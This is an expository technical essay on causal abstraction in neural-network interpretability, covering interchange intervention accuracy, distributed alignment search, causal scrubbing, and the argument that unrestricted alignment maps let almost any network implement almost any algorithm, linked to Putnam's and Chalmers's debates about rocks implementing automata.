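Some useful changes are not hard interventions on any variable in the model. Suppose a variable holds 352 and we set its tens digit to 9. The result is 392, but 417 would have become 497, so the new value depends on the old one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) calls any operation that turns a model's mechanisms into other mechanisms an "interventional". In this framework, a collection of interventionals can be treated as hard interventions on a new set of variables if changes to different variables give the same result in either order and a second change to the same variable completely overrides the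 first. Setting digits meets both conditions, so each digit can count as a variable. Flipping a bit fails the second condition, because flipping it twice restores the original value.

### When one model abstracts another

Let L be a low-level model, such as a network, and H a high-level one, such as an algorithm. An exact transformation from L to H consists of a map τ, which translates values of L's variables into values of H's, and a map ω, which translates interventions. If we intervene on the network and translate the resulting values, we must get the same values as when we translate the intervention and run the algorithm with it:

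τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)) for every intervention i that ω translates.

This definition lets τ compute each high-level variable from any part of the network. Constructive abstraction is stricter, because it gives each high-level variable a place of its own. We divide the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, with one group Π_X for each high-level variable X and an optional group of leftovers. A map π_X then turns the values in Π_X into a value of X. These choices determine both τ and ω:

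- τ gives each X the value π_X(u), where u is the list of values in Π_X.
- ω turns "set Π_X to u" into "set X to π_X(u)".

H is a constructive abstraction of L if this τ and ω form an exact transformation. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that we can always build the grouping and its maps by first dropping the leftover variables, then merging each group into a single variable, and then merging values that the algorithm doesn't distinguish.

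### A network that implements the three-gate circuit

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small ReLU network, with weights set by hand, that implements the three-gate circuit in this sense. Its first hidden layer compares the items in each pair:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

Write p for h₁ + h₂ and q for h₃ + h₄. When the inputs are 0s and 1s, p is 0 if the first two items match and 1 if they differ, and q does the same for the other two. The second hidden layer and the output are

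k₁ = ReLU(p − q), k₂ = ReLU(q − p), k₃ = p, k₄ = q,

y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄) = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)).

The network's answer C is 1 if y is 0, and 0 if y is positive.

| First pair | Second pair | p | q | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| different | same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| same | different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | ReLU(−1.98) = 0 | 1 |

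The last two weights have to be negative, because with +0.99, y would be 1.98 in the bottom row and the answer would be wrong. The inputs also have to be binary, or at least not too uneven. For the input (200, 0, 1, 0), p is 200 and q is 1, so y is 199 − 198.99 = 0.01 and the answer is 0, although both pairs differ.

To match the network to the circuit, we assign h₁ and h₂ to B1, h₃ and h₄ to B2, and y to C. We leave out the second hidden layer. B1 is 1 if h₁ = h₂, and B2 is 1 if h₃ = h₄. If (h₁, h₂) is (1, 0) or (0, 1), the two items are "different", and the circuit does not record which was larger.

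To perform an interchange intervention, we run the network on the base input (0, 0, 1, 0) and replace h₁ and h₂ with their values from a run on the source input (0, 1, 1, 1).

| | Base run | Source run | Base run with h₁, h₂ from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| Second hidden layer | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| y | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
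| Network's answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B1, B2 in the circuit | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Circuit's answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The base and source runs both give the answer 0, but combining them gives 1, as the circuit predicts. A network that carried a finished answer forward from either run would give 0.

We can also check every other case. With binary inputs, (h₁, h₂) can only be (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1), and so can (h₃, h₄). The output depends only on p and q, so every intervention that uses these values leads to one of the four rows in the first table, all of which are correct.

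The match can fail for hidden values that no input produces. If we set both h₁ and h₂ to 1, the rule "B1 is 1 if h₁ = h₂" gives "same". But p is then 2, and if q is 0, y is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02. The network's answer is therefore 0, while the circuit's is 1. Geiger, Harding and Icard's definition applies only to hidden values that actual inputs produce, so it excludes this case.

### Translation and implementation

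Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own set of neurons, so we often need to re-express their activations first. A translation is a one-to-one map τ from the settings of a model's variables to the settings of a new set of variables. The translated model τ(M) has the mechanisms

F\* = τ ∘ F ∘ τ⁻¹,

which convert the new values into the old ones, apply the original mechanisms, and convert the results back. A translation loses no information, and every hard intervention on the new variables corresponds to some operation on the old model.

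That operation can be complicated. In Geiger, Harding and Icard's disputed circuit, where D2 is the final answer, the translation sets B1 = D1 and B2 = XNOR(D1, D2). To set B1 to 1, we fix D1 at 1 and replace D2's mechanism with XNOR(A3, A4). To set B1 to 0, we fix D1 at 0 and make D2 the opposite of XNOR(A3, A4). Changing one variable in the three-gate circuit therefore requires changing two mechanisms in the disputed circuit.

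Geiger, Harding and Icard combine translation and constructive abstraction in their definition of implementation:

L implements H, relative to a class 𝒞 of translations, if H is a constructive abstraction of τ(L) for some τ in 𝒞.

Here 𝒞 is the admissible class, and constructive abstraction is the test that the translated network must pass. The ReLU network passes without any translation, while a trained network may pass only after a rotation. The choice of 𝒞 matters because Sutter and colleagues proved that almost any network implements almost any algorithm if 𝒞 is unrestricted.

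### Interchange intervention accuracy

For a trained network, we usually don't know which activations mean "B1 is 1", so we can't write down π_B1 in advance. Interchange interventions avoid this problem because we can choose a source input on which B1 has the value we want and copy whatever activations it produces. To test a proposed location for B1, we

1. choose a base input and a source input;
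2. run the network on the source and record the activations at the proposed location;
3. run the network on the base, overwrite that location with the recorded activations, and note the answer;
4. run the algorithm on the base, with B1 set to its value on the source; and
5. check whether the two answers agree.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of trials in which the network and the algorithm agree. Four binary items give 16 inputs, so there are 256 base-source pairs for B1 and another 256 for B2. Changing both variables at once, with a separate source for each, gives 4,096 combinations. If the base and source are always the same input, IIA equals the network's ordinary accuracy, assuming the algorithm is always right.

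An IIA score means little until we know what score a useless location would get. Suppose the network solves the task, but interventions on the proposed location for B1 never change its answer, which is what the algorithm predicts whenever B1 has the same value on the base and the source. If half of all pairs match, B1 has the same value on 50% of trials. But if we draw items at random from a set of ten, only 10% of pairs match. B1 then has the same value on 0.1² + 0.9² = 82% of trials, so an IIA of 82% would be no evidence that the location encodes B1.

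IIA is also an average, so a network can score 99% while failing on every example of one rare kind. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues treat IIA as one of many possible measures of approximate abstraction, and mention another that uses the largest error instead of the average. An engineer who plans to edit B1 in a system where mistakes have serious consequences may prefer that measure.

### Distributed alignment search

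Geiger, Wu and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS) to find variables that are spread across many neurons. Earlier methods assigned each variable to a set of neurons and tried the possible sets one by one. DAS instead uses gradient descent to learn a rotation R of a layer's activations, and assigns some of the rotated coordinates to each variable. The network's weights stay fixed. For the three-gate circuit, each training step works as follows:

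1. Run the network on a base input b and two source inputs, s₁ for B1 and s₂ for B2, and record the layer's activations h(b), h(s₁) and h(s₂).
2. Rotate all three vectors.
3. In the rotated base vector, replace the coordinates for B1 with those from s₁ and the coordinates for B2 with those from s₂.
4. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its computation.
5. Compare the output with the circuit's answer under the same intervention, and adjust R to reduce the error.

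Steps 2 to 4 replace the layer's activations with

h_new = R⁻¹[P₀Rh(b) + P₁Rh(s₁) + P₂Rh(s₂)],

where P₁ keeps the coordinates assigned to B1 and sets the rest to zero, P₂ does the same for B2, and P₀ keeps the coordinates assigned to neither. In the two-neuron AND network, for example, switching the first input from 0 to 1 in this way moves the hidden layer from (−0.34, 0.94) to (0.60, 1.28). Both neurons change, although the algorithm has changed only one variable.

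In the main experiment, Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on the hierarchical equality task, with a random vector for each item. It was perfectly accurate on vectors it had not seen in training. They then tested three algorithms, all of which solve the task, on layers of 16 and 32 neurons. The ranges below cover the different sizes of layer and numbers of coordinates per variable:

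| Intermediate variables in the algorithm | IIA, first layer | IIA, second layer | IIA, third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 and B2 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.51–0.67 | 0.49–0.53 |
| B1 only | 0.85–0.99 | 0.54–0.65 | 0.50 |
| First item | 0.49–0.52 | 0.52–0.55 | 0.50–0.52 |

In the first layer, DAS found the three-gate circuit almost perfectly, whereas alignments to sets of neurons had scored at most 0.73. With 16 neurons, DAS reached an IIA of 0.88 using one coordinate per variable, 0.97 using two and 1.00 using eight. These scores are the best of three runs and come from the same examples that were used to train the rotation, so they may be slightly too high, but not by enough to explain the gap between 1.00 and 0.73.

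The results also rule out the algorithm that carries the first item forward and leaves all the comparing to the last step. It scored no better than chance, even though DAS had as much freedom to find it. The high scores for B1 alone are consistent with the three-gate circuit, since dropping B2 from the circuit leaves the B1-only algorithm. Scores for both the circuit and the B1-only algorithm fall in the later layers, presumably because the network has already combined B1 and B2 there. The evidence for the three-gate circuit therefore applies to the first layer.

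### A variable or its ingredients?

Even a perfect IIA for B1 does not show that the network has compared the two items by that layer. The layer might still hold both items, with later layers comparing them. Copying the pair from a source run would then have the same effect on the answer as copying the result of the comparison.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues checked for this by training a second rotation inside the coordinates for B1 to look for a part that carried only the first item. The resulting IIA was 0.50 to 0.51, so they concluded that the network had stored the relation and discarded the items.

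The same check gave the opposite result for BERT. The task was to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, as "in a taxi" implies "in a car". In the ninth layer, DAS found a variable for whether the first word implies the second, with an IIA of 1.00. But the second rotation split this variable into the identities of the two words, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98, so the variable represented the two words rather than the relation between them.

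The exact definition has the same weakness. Suppose the first layer of a network copies four binary items, and the later layers look up the answer in a table with sixteen rows. We assign the copies of the first two items to B1 and let π_B1 check whether they are equal, and do the same for the last two items with B2 and π_B2. Every intervention gives the answer that the three-gate circuit predicts, because the table is right for any four items. The circuit is therefore a constructive abstraction of a network that has memorised its answers, and π_B1 and π_B2, rather than the network, do two of the three comparisons. Restricting the class of translations does not help, because this example needs no translation.

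*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) proposes a stronger, mechanism-level condition, which matches each mechanism of the algorithm with its own part of the network. Running that part and then translating its output must give the same result as translating its input and then applying the mechanism. The table network still passes, because copying two items and then checking whether they are equal gives the same result as an XNOR gate. The strictest version allows no translation between the values at the two levels. It would reject the table network, but it would also reject the ReLU network, which stores B1 as a pair of numbers. For claims about what a network has already computed, a second search like the one on BERT is more useful.

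Geiger, Wu and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks, which solve the task no better than chance. DAS raised IIA in layers orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input, but not in small layers. Evidently, a rotation of a very large layer has enough free parameters for DAS to find patterns in random weights. This is less of a concern for the main result, which used layers of 16 and 32 neurons.

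### Which re-expressions preserve every abstraction?

DAS searches for the coordinates that belong to each high-level variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) shows how much further we can re-express the activations, once we have found those coordinates, without losing the abstraction. The result applies to any model whose coordinates fall into non-overlapping blocks, one for each high-level variable.

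Let T be a one-to-one map of the model's states. When we apply T, we also carry the mechanisms and interventions over to the new coordinates, as in a translation. The theorem says that T preserves every constructive abstraction built on the blocks exactly when

T = σ ∘ D,

where D applies a separate one-to-one map within each block, and σ reorders the coordinates. (σ may move a coordinate only to a position with the same possible values.) We also have to keep track of where σ sends each block's coordinates, because they need not stay next to one another.

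In the ReLU network, for example, we can replace (h₁, h₂) with (h₁ + h₂, h₁ − h₂), or with any other one-to-one code, even a non-linear one. We can also swap the positions of h₂ and h₃, as long as we remember that the first and third positions now belong to B1, but we can't add h₃ to h₁.

Maps of this form preserve every abstraction because we can undo σ and D separately for each block. Each high-level variable therefore still depends on one group of coordinates, and setting a block to fixed values still means setting a group to fixed values. To prove that no other map preserves every abstraction, Zaghw and colleagues consider the most detailed abstraction, in which each high-level variable is the complete content of its block. If T preserves this abstraction, we can recover the content of each original block from a single group of new coordinates. Different values of that group must give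 different contents, or two new states would correspond to the same old state. T therefore acts on each block separately, apart from the reordering.

A two-variable example shows what goes wrong with other maps. Let x₁ and x₂ be binary, each in its own block, and write ⊕ for XOR. The map

T(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₂) = (y₁, y₂)

is one-to-one, but it mixes the blocks. Suppose we set x₁ to 0. If x₂ is 0, the new coordinates are (0, 0), and if x₂ is 1, they are (1, 1). What used to mean "set x₁ to 0" now means "copy y₂ into y₁", which is not a hard intervention. The variables have also lost their separate places, because x₁ is y₁ ⊕ y₂ and x₂ is y₂, so both depend on y₂. The two descriptions still agree under matching operations, so we still have an exact transformation, but it is no longer a constructive abstraction.

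The relabelling that connects the disputed circuit to the three-gate one has the same form, with XNOR in place of XOR. The theorem therefore gives some support to the view that the two circuits use different methods, provided that D1 and D2 count as separate blocks and that changing one variable should never require changing another's mechanism. If each neuron is a block, rotations that mix neurons are also outside the class, so rotating a layer can reveal an abstraction that was invisible in the individual neurons, or hide one that was visible.

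A map outside the class must break at least one abstraction, but it may spare others. Take four binary variables in the blocks {x₁, x₂} and {x₃, x₄}, and let the high-level variables be Z₁ = x₁ ⊕ x₂ and Z₂ = x₃ ⊕ x₄. The map

T₊(x) = (x₁ ⊕ x₃, x₂ ⊕ x₃, x₃, x₄)

adds x₃ to both coordinates of the first block, so it mixes the blocks. But the two copies of x₃ cancel in Z₁, because (x₁ ⊕ x₃) ⊕ (x₂ ⊕ x₃) = x₁ ⊕ x₂. For instance, (1, 0, 1, 0) becomes (0, 1, 1, 0), and both Z₁ and Z₂ are 1 before and after.

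Zaghw and colleagues count this abstraction as preserved, and each high-level variable still depends only on its own block. However, an intervention that sets the first block to (1, 0) in the old coordinates sets it to either (1, 0) or (0, 1) in the new ones, depending on x₃. Both values make Z₁ equal to 1, so the intervention still has the right high-level effect, but it no longer sets the block to fixed values.

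The theorem takes the blocks and the abstraction as given, and covers only exact abstractions. Zaghw and colleagues also tried the idea on trained networks, where the match can only be approximate. They trained a reference autoencoder and ten others on synthetic data with two blocks of hidden factors, and kept the reference and the four others that reconstructed the data well. They edited one block of the reference network to change a single factor, and transferred the edit to the other four networks using maps fitted between matching blocks. The outputs differed from the correct ones by about 0.9% to 1.2% of the data's variance, compared with about 0.8% for reconstruction without an edit. This is a good result, but the setting was easy because the design of the networks matched the process that generated the data.

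### Causal scrubbing and locally consistent abstractions

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed a test called causal scrubbing. Its interchange interventions replace activations only with others that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right. Suppose we run the ReLU network on (0, 0, 1, 0), where B1 is 1. Causal scrubbing may replace h₁ and h₂ with their values on (1, 1, 0, 1), where B1 is also 1, and it replaces anything irrelevant under the hypothesis with its value on a random input. If the network's average output stays the same, the hypothesis passes. Causal scrubbing never changes B1 from 1 to 0 to see whether the answer flips. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues classify it as a test of whether part of a network is sufficient for a behaviour, because it doesn't match interventions on the network with interventions on the algorithm.

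Erik, who proposed a third method called locally consistent abstractions, compares all of them in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research. His method checks one step of the computation at a time. It learns a map π_X for each high-level variable X, and requires that computing X's part of the network from its inputs u and then translating gives the same result as translating u and then applying the algorithm's mechanism:

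π_X(F_L(u)) = F_H(π(u)).

Each of the methods accepts some hypotheses that another rejects:

| Hypothesis | IIA | Causal scrubbing | Locally consistent abstraction | Full causal abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every part of the network matters and just stores its inputs | rejects | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Invented steps that do not affect the output | accepts | accepts | rejects | rejects |
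| Only one of two identical circuits exists | rejects | rejects | often accepts | rejects |

Causal scrubbing accepts the first hypothesis for any network. If every part stores everything it receives, any change to an activation also changes a value in the hypothesis, so causal scrubbing can't replace any activations. The other methods reject this hypothesis because they compare its values with the network's, and a stored list of inputs is not the network's answer.

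For the second hypothesis, suppose that a network's hidden neurons and output are always 0. An analyst claims that the network computes B1 and B2, then outputs 0 whatever their values. Every interchange intervention gives 0 in both the network and the algorithm, so IIA is 100%. The claim fails under the other two methods because they also compare intermediate values, and no map can recover B1 from neurons that are always 0. IIA can therefore be perfect even when the full algorithm is not an abstraction of the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give a condition that rules out this case. The abstraction fails if two inputs produce the same activations at B1's supposed location but have different values of B1.

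IIA can also be high for a false hypothesis if we change only one variable at a time. Suppose a network runs five copies of the same computation and outputs the majority answer. Changing one copy never changes the output, so an analyst can assign the copies false and conflicting roles that still pass every such test. Changing several variables at once exposes the error. Causal scrubbing can also give the same neuron different values on different paths to the output, but its running time can then grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

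In the third row of the table, the network averages the results of two copies of a circuit. If an analyst knows about only one copy and changes its result from 1 to 0, the output becomes 0.5 instead of the 0 expected under the hypothesis. IIA and causal scrubbing can detect this because they follow changes through to the output. Locally consistent abstraction often misses it because it never feeds a changed value into the later steps, and on ordinary inputs the average of two equal results is the same as either one. An engineer who wants to edit the network needs to know about the second copy, but someone who only wants to know how the network reaches its usual answers could reasonably accept the hypothesis with one.

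## What happens when any alignment map is allowed?

Distributed alignment search is restricted to rotations, but the definition of implementation doesn't require this restriction. If we allow any alignment map, almost any network implements almost any algorithm. Philosophers reached a similar conclusion about rocks and walls decades earlier, and much of the current debate about networks already appeared in theirs.

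### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. The rock's exact physical state never repeats, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it, so we can call its states in the seven successive minutes s₁ to s₇. Now define

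A = s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇, B = s₂ or s₄ or s₆.

The rock then goes through ABABABA, just as the automaton does. The same method works for any other automaton that takes no input.

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle similarly argued that his wall could count as running WordStar, an early word processor. He summed up his view in The New York Review of Books as "syntax is not intrinsic to physics", meaning that a system computes something only relative to someone's interpretation of it.

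Both arguments depend on the assumption that a system implements a computation whenever some mapping matches its states to the computation's sequence of states. *Computation in Context* (2024) reports that philosophers widely reject this standard, though finding a better one is difficult.

### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers objects that Putnam's mapping describes only what the rock happened to do in those seven minutes. To implement an automaton whose rule takes state A to state B, a system must also be one that would go to B if it were in A, however it got there and whatever its surroundings were doing. This must hold for every state in the rule, including states the system never visits on a given run.

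He then shows that this requirement is easy to meet. Suppose a system contains a clock, which steps reliably through a sequence of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. We can map the clock's successive readings to a run of the automaton, using a different dial setting for each starting state. Every transition is then reliable and every state is covered, so any system with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input.

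Inputs make the task harder, because the next state now depends on the input as well as the current state. Suppose the system also keeps a list of all its inputs so far. Each history of inputs then leaves it in a different state, and we can map that state to whichever state the automaton would have reached after the same history. With a list and a dial, a system implements every automaton that gives the same outputs. For example, such a system that always outputs 0 would implement a program that works out whether its input is prime and then outputs 0 either way, although we would do all the arithmetic ourselves when constructing the mapping. Chalmers calls this result counterintuitive but sees no way to avoid it for automata of this kind.

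His solution is to require structured states. In what he calls a combinatorial state automaton, each state is a list of components, and each component must correspond to its own region of the physical system. The rules must hold for every combination of component values, including combinations assembled from different runs. An interchange intervention tests this in a network by combining part of one run with the rest of another.

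A list of inputs no longer suffices, because recombining components from different histories usually produces the wrong next state. A cheating system could avoid this error only if every component recorded the full contents of all the others. With three components, such a system would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large after 100 steps. No realistic system could grow this much, but Chalmers was still troubled that such a system was logically possible, and he left open what further condition would exclude it.

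This reply depends on the requirement of separate regions. Chalmers shows that if an arbitrary mapping of the whole system can determine each component's value, the structured automaton is no harder to implement than an unstructured one. An unrestricted alignment map allows this within a layer, because each new coordinate can depend on every neuron.

### The theorem

Sutter and colleagues prove that an algorithm is an abstraction of a network, under some one-to-one map of each layer, if five assumptions hold:

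1. We could list all the possible inputs, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Every layer distinguishes all inputs, so no two inputs produce the same activations.
3. At every layer, each possible answer is the clear winner for at least one vector of activations.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
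5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

The interventions may use any values that arise from actual inputs, or from earlier interventions of the same kind. None of the assumptions concerns how the network reaches its answers. So if we allow all one-to-one maps, learning that a network implements the three-gate circuit adds nothing to what we already knew from its outputs, its size and its ability to keep inputs apart. Putnam had drawn a similar conclusion about minds. If having a mind means implementing the right automaton, and any system with the right inputs and outputs implements it, then whether a system has a mind depends only on its behaviour.

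The assumption most likely to fail is that different inputs produce different activations, since ReLU turns all negative numbers into zero. In Geiger, Harding and Icard's hand-built ReLU network, the first hidden layer holds ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are 0 whether the first pair is (0, 0) or (1, 1). No map can recover the first item from this layer, so the claim that the network carries the first item forward is false even with unrestricted maps. But many networks do produce different activations for different inputs. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost certainly do, if we ignore rounding. Among 1,280,000 inputs to a small network trained on the equality task, they found no two with the same activations.

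### A four-input example

We can see how the proof works in a network that computes AND for two bits. Its hidden layer copies the inputs (h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂), and the network outputs 1 if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.5. Suppose an analyst claims that the network first computes V = XOR(x₁, x₂) and then outputs 1 if x₁ is 1 and V is 0. This algorithm computes AND correctly, but the network has no step that computes V.

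The hidden layer has a different vector for each input, so we can number the vectors 1 to 4 for the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), in that order. Let the alignment map φ send vector number n to the coordinates (n, n). We let the first coordinate store V, where 1 and 4 mean V = 0, and 2 and 3 mean V = 1. The second coordinate is not used for V, but it still identifies the input.

An interchange intervention on V takes the first coordinate from the source and keeps the spare one from the base. The analyst's algorithm predicts these answers:

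| | Source (0, 0), V = 0 | Source (0, 1), V = 1 | Source (1, 0), V = 1 | Source (1, 1), V = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Base (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On the diagonal, base and source are the same, so the network runs normally and gives the right answer. No input produces the other twelve combinations, such as (1, 3), so we can choose which hidden vectors φ⁻¹ sends them to. Three of them should give the answer 1, so we send these to (10, 1), (10, 2) and (10, 3), where h₁ + h₂ is well above 1.5. We send the other nine to (−10, 1), (−10, 2) and so on up to (−10, 9), where the sum is negative. We can then pair off the remaining points of the plane in any one-to-one way.

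For example, with base (1, 0) and source (0, 0), the new coordinates are (1, 3), which φ⁻¹ maps to (10, 1). The sum is 11, so the network outputs 1, as the algorithm predicts. All sixteen interventions succeed, so the analyst's false claim gets a perfect score.

No linear map could do this. With a linear map, the change that an intervention makes to the hidden layer depends only on the difference between source and base. That difference is the same for base (1, 0) and source (0, 0) as for base (1, 1) and source (0, 1), so both interventions must change h₁ + h₂ by the same amount. But the algorithm requires the sum to rise from 1 to more than 1.5 in the first case, and to fall from 2 to 1.5 or less in the second.

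The full proof applies this idea layer by layer. Each new coordinate identifies the whole state of the layer, so we can read any variable from any coordinate, and the spare coordinates carry all the information used in later steps. There are at most countably many recombined states. But uncountably many hidden vectors give any particular answer, because when one answer scores clearly highest, small changes to the vector don't change it. So there is always an unused vector that gives the right answer.

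This is close to Chalmers's exploding system, in which every component recorded all the others. The network doesn't need to grow, because the proof treats each activation as a real number, which can hold unlimited information. Actual computers store activations with limited precision, so the theorem alone doesn't show that anyone could find such a map in practice.

### What flexible maps can learn

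Sutter and colleagues tested this with three kinds of map. The simplest assigned individual neurons to variables, and the next allowed rotations and reflections. The most flexible was a RevNet, a reversible non-linear network. It splits the activations into two halves and repeatedly adds a non-linear function of one half to the other. We can undo each addition by subtracting the same function.

They trained a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons on the hierarchical equality task. With rotations as the alignment map, the match with the three-gate circuit was good in the early layers and much worse in the third, much as Geiger, Wu and colleagues had found. With a ten-layer RevNet as the map, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. The conclusion that the network holds B1 and B2 early on and then combines them therefore depends on the choice of map.

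The score of over 80% on an untrained network came from the same task, where guessing would give about 50%. As training went on, simpler maps also began to score well.

The most striking results come from language models doing indirect object identification, a task Sun and Toneva also used. A sentence introduces two people and says that one of them gives something away, and the model should name the other. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses it to choose between the two names. Sutter and colleagues looked for this variable in the middle layer of Pythia models of four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. Pythia models have public checkpoints from throughout training.

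Only the two larger models learned the task, yet the RevNet achieved a perfect match with untrained models of all four sizes. On the largest model, an eight-layer RevNet scored nearly 100% at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The scores of linear maps rose roughly as the model's accuracy did.

These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The AND example suggests how this can happen. When an intervention produces a state that no input would produce, the map can be chosen so that the resulting hidden vectors give the right answer, even if the network would get the original sentence wrong.

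### Where the maps fail

On the equality task, the RevNet never matched the network to the first-argument algorithm, which carries the first item forward. The score stayed near 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists if its assumptions hold.

To find out why, Sutter and colleagues measured the RevNet's accuracy on the interventions it was trained on. It scored no more than 55% with 1,280,000 training interventions, but over 99% with only 1,000. The RevNet could therefore learn a suitable map for a small set of interventions, but one for the full set was probably too complicated for it.

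The trained network had also made the task difficult by moving inputs with the same B1 and B2 close together. The closest two inputs with the same values were 0.085 apart at the input but only about 0.0003 apart in the third layer. For the closest two inputs with different values, the distance fell from 0.16 to 0.015. The network still distinguished the first items, but only by tiny differences that a map would have to magnify.

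The perfect score for untrained language models in the main experiment came from test sentences that were new but could contain names from the sentences used to train the map. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, they could no longer find a map that worked for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the RevNet still scored 100%, and a linear map did reasonably well. The map for the untrained model had probably learned which activations would make that network favour each familiar name, which doesn't help with unfamiliar names.

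In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, reversible networks learned nearly perfect maps for the three-gate circuit in every layer of the trained network, and for untrained language models when the names were familiar. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that Sutter and colleagues had a "strikingly difficult" time finding suitable interventions, which "could not even be learned" with reversible networks. That is true of the first-argument algorithm and of the untrained language model with new names, but not of the results above. We therefore can't rely on the difficulty of learning a map to prevent false claims.

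### Implementation without explanation

Even so, Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements an algorithm if there is any one-to-one map under which the two match. Such a map guarantees control in principle. For each change to a variable in the algorithm, there is an operation on the network with the corresponding effect, and we can change one variable without disturbing the others. They see no reason for a theory of causal explanation based on manipulation and control to require more.

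They avoid triviality by separating implementation from explanation. A true claim that a network implements an algorithm may explain very little. They argue that if we cared only about one network's behaviour on a fixed list of inputs, such a map would give about as good a causal explanation as we could ask for. But we usually see only a small sample of what a system does, we want to know how it will behave after further training, and the task is often open-ended. A good explanation should therefore help us predict new cases.

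The AND example suggests that the guarantee of control means less than it seems to. To "set V to 0" for the base (1, 0), we write (10, 1) into the hidden layer, a vector we chose because we already knew it makes the network output 1. The map gives us control over the network's output, but we already had that control, and V adds nothing to it.

Geiger, Harding and Icard's own test case is the disputed circuit, which they call M\*. It computes its answer, D2, directly from all four items. The rule that translates M\* into the three-gate circuit, B2 = XNOR(D1, D2), is short and works the same way for every input, unlike the map for AND. But it makes B2 a strange sort of representation, because no part of M\* holds the result of comparing the last two items. They conclude that an operation on the circuit, rather than a set of activations, represents sameness in M\*.

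They illustrate the value of the three-gate circuit with the example of a child who can do the task with shapes and faces. If she compares each pair and then compares the results, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we can predict that she will manage a version with shapes and arrows, because she only has to treat the arrows as new values of A3 and A4.

M\* might not extend so easily. With two possible shapes and two arrows, D2 has to be right on sixteen combinations if it works as a single step, while B2 in the three-gate circuit has to be right on only four. The two methods would also tend to make different mistakes. If a three-gate system wrongly classifies two up arrows as different, it will give the wrong answer whatever the shapes are. M\* could be wrong for some shapes and not others, and XNOR(D1, D2) would then no longer depend only on the arrows.

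But if M\* gets every new case right, the three-gate circuit predicts all its answers. The argument from generalisation then gives us no reason to reject the three-gate explanation, unless we also want to predict how the system learns.

### Can generalisation supply the missing limit?

Testing on new cases does exclude some false claims. The untrained language model appeared to implement the algorithm with familiar names but not with new ones. However, the new sentences in the original test were also new cases, so we have to decide which kinds of new case matter before we can learn anything from the test.

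In the equality task, the RevNet scored over 80% on the untrained network even though the test items were random vectors and so almost certainly all new. A flexible map can learn to compare items in general, and its success on new items is then evidence about the map rather than the network, much as a powerful probe's success can be evidence about the probe. Generalising may also be easier in the equality task because the answer is always yes or no, whereas each new name is a new answer.

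Generalisation also fails to choose between algorithms that compute the same function. Sutter and colleagues showed this with a task on three pairs of items. Write E1, E2 and E3 for whether the items in each pair are equal. The answer is

(E1 and E2) or (E2 and E3), which equals E2 and (E1 or E3).

The left-hand side suggests an algorithm with the intermediate variables "E1 and E2" and "E2 and E3", while the right-hand side suggests one with "E2" and "E1 or E3". Both algorithms give the same answer on every input, so more ordinary data could not distinguish them.

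Sutter and colleagues used interchange interventions to train some networks to follow the left-hand algorithm and others to follow the right-hand one, then tested both algorithms on each network. With neuron or linear maps, the algorithm that a network had been trained to follow matched perfectly in the second layer, while the other scored about 75% in networks trained on the left-hand algorithm and 65% in those trained on the right-hand one. With a RevNet, which is a more flexible map, the difference almost or entirely vanished, even on held-out interventions. This is the strongest of their experiments because they knew which algorithm each network had learned.

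### Can naturalness?

We could instead require that variables correspond to natural states of the network, which would rule out disjunctions such as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇". Chalmers doubts that any objective distinction between natural and unnatural states could support this requirement. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that the requirement would need a justification beyond manipulation and control.

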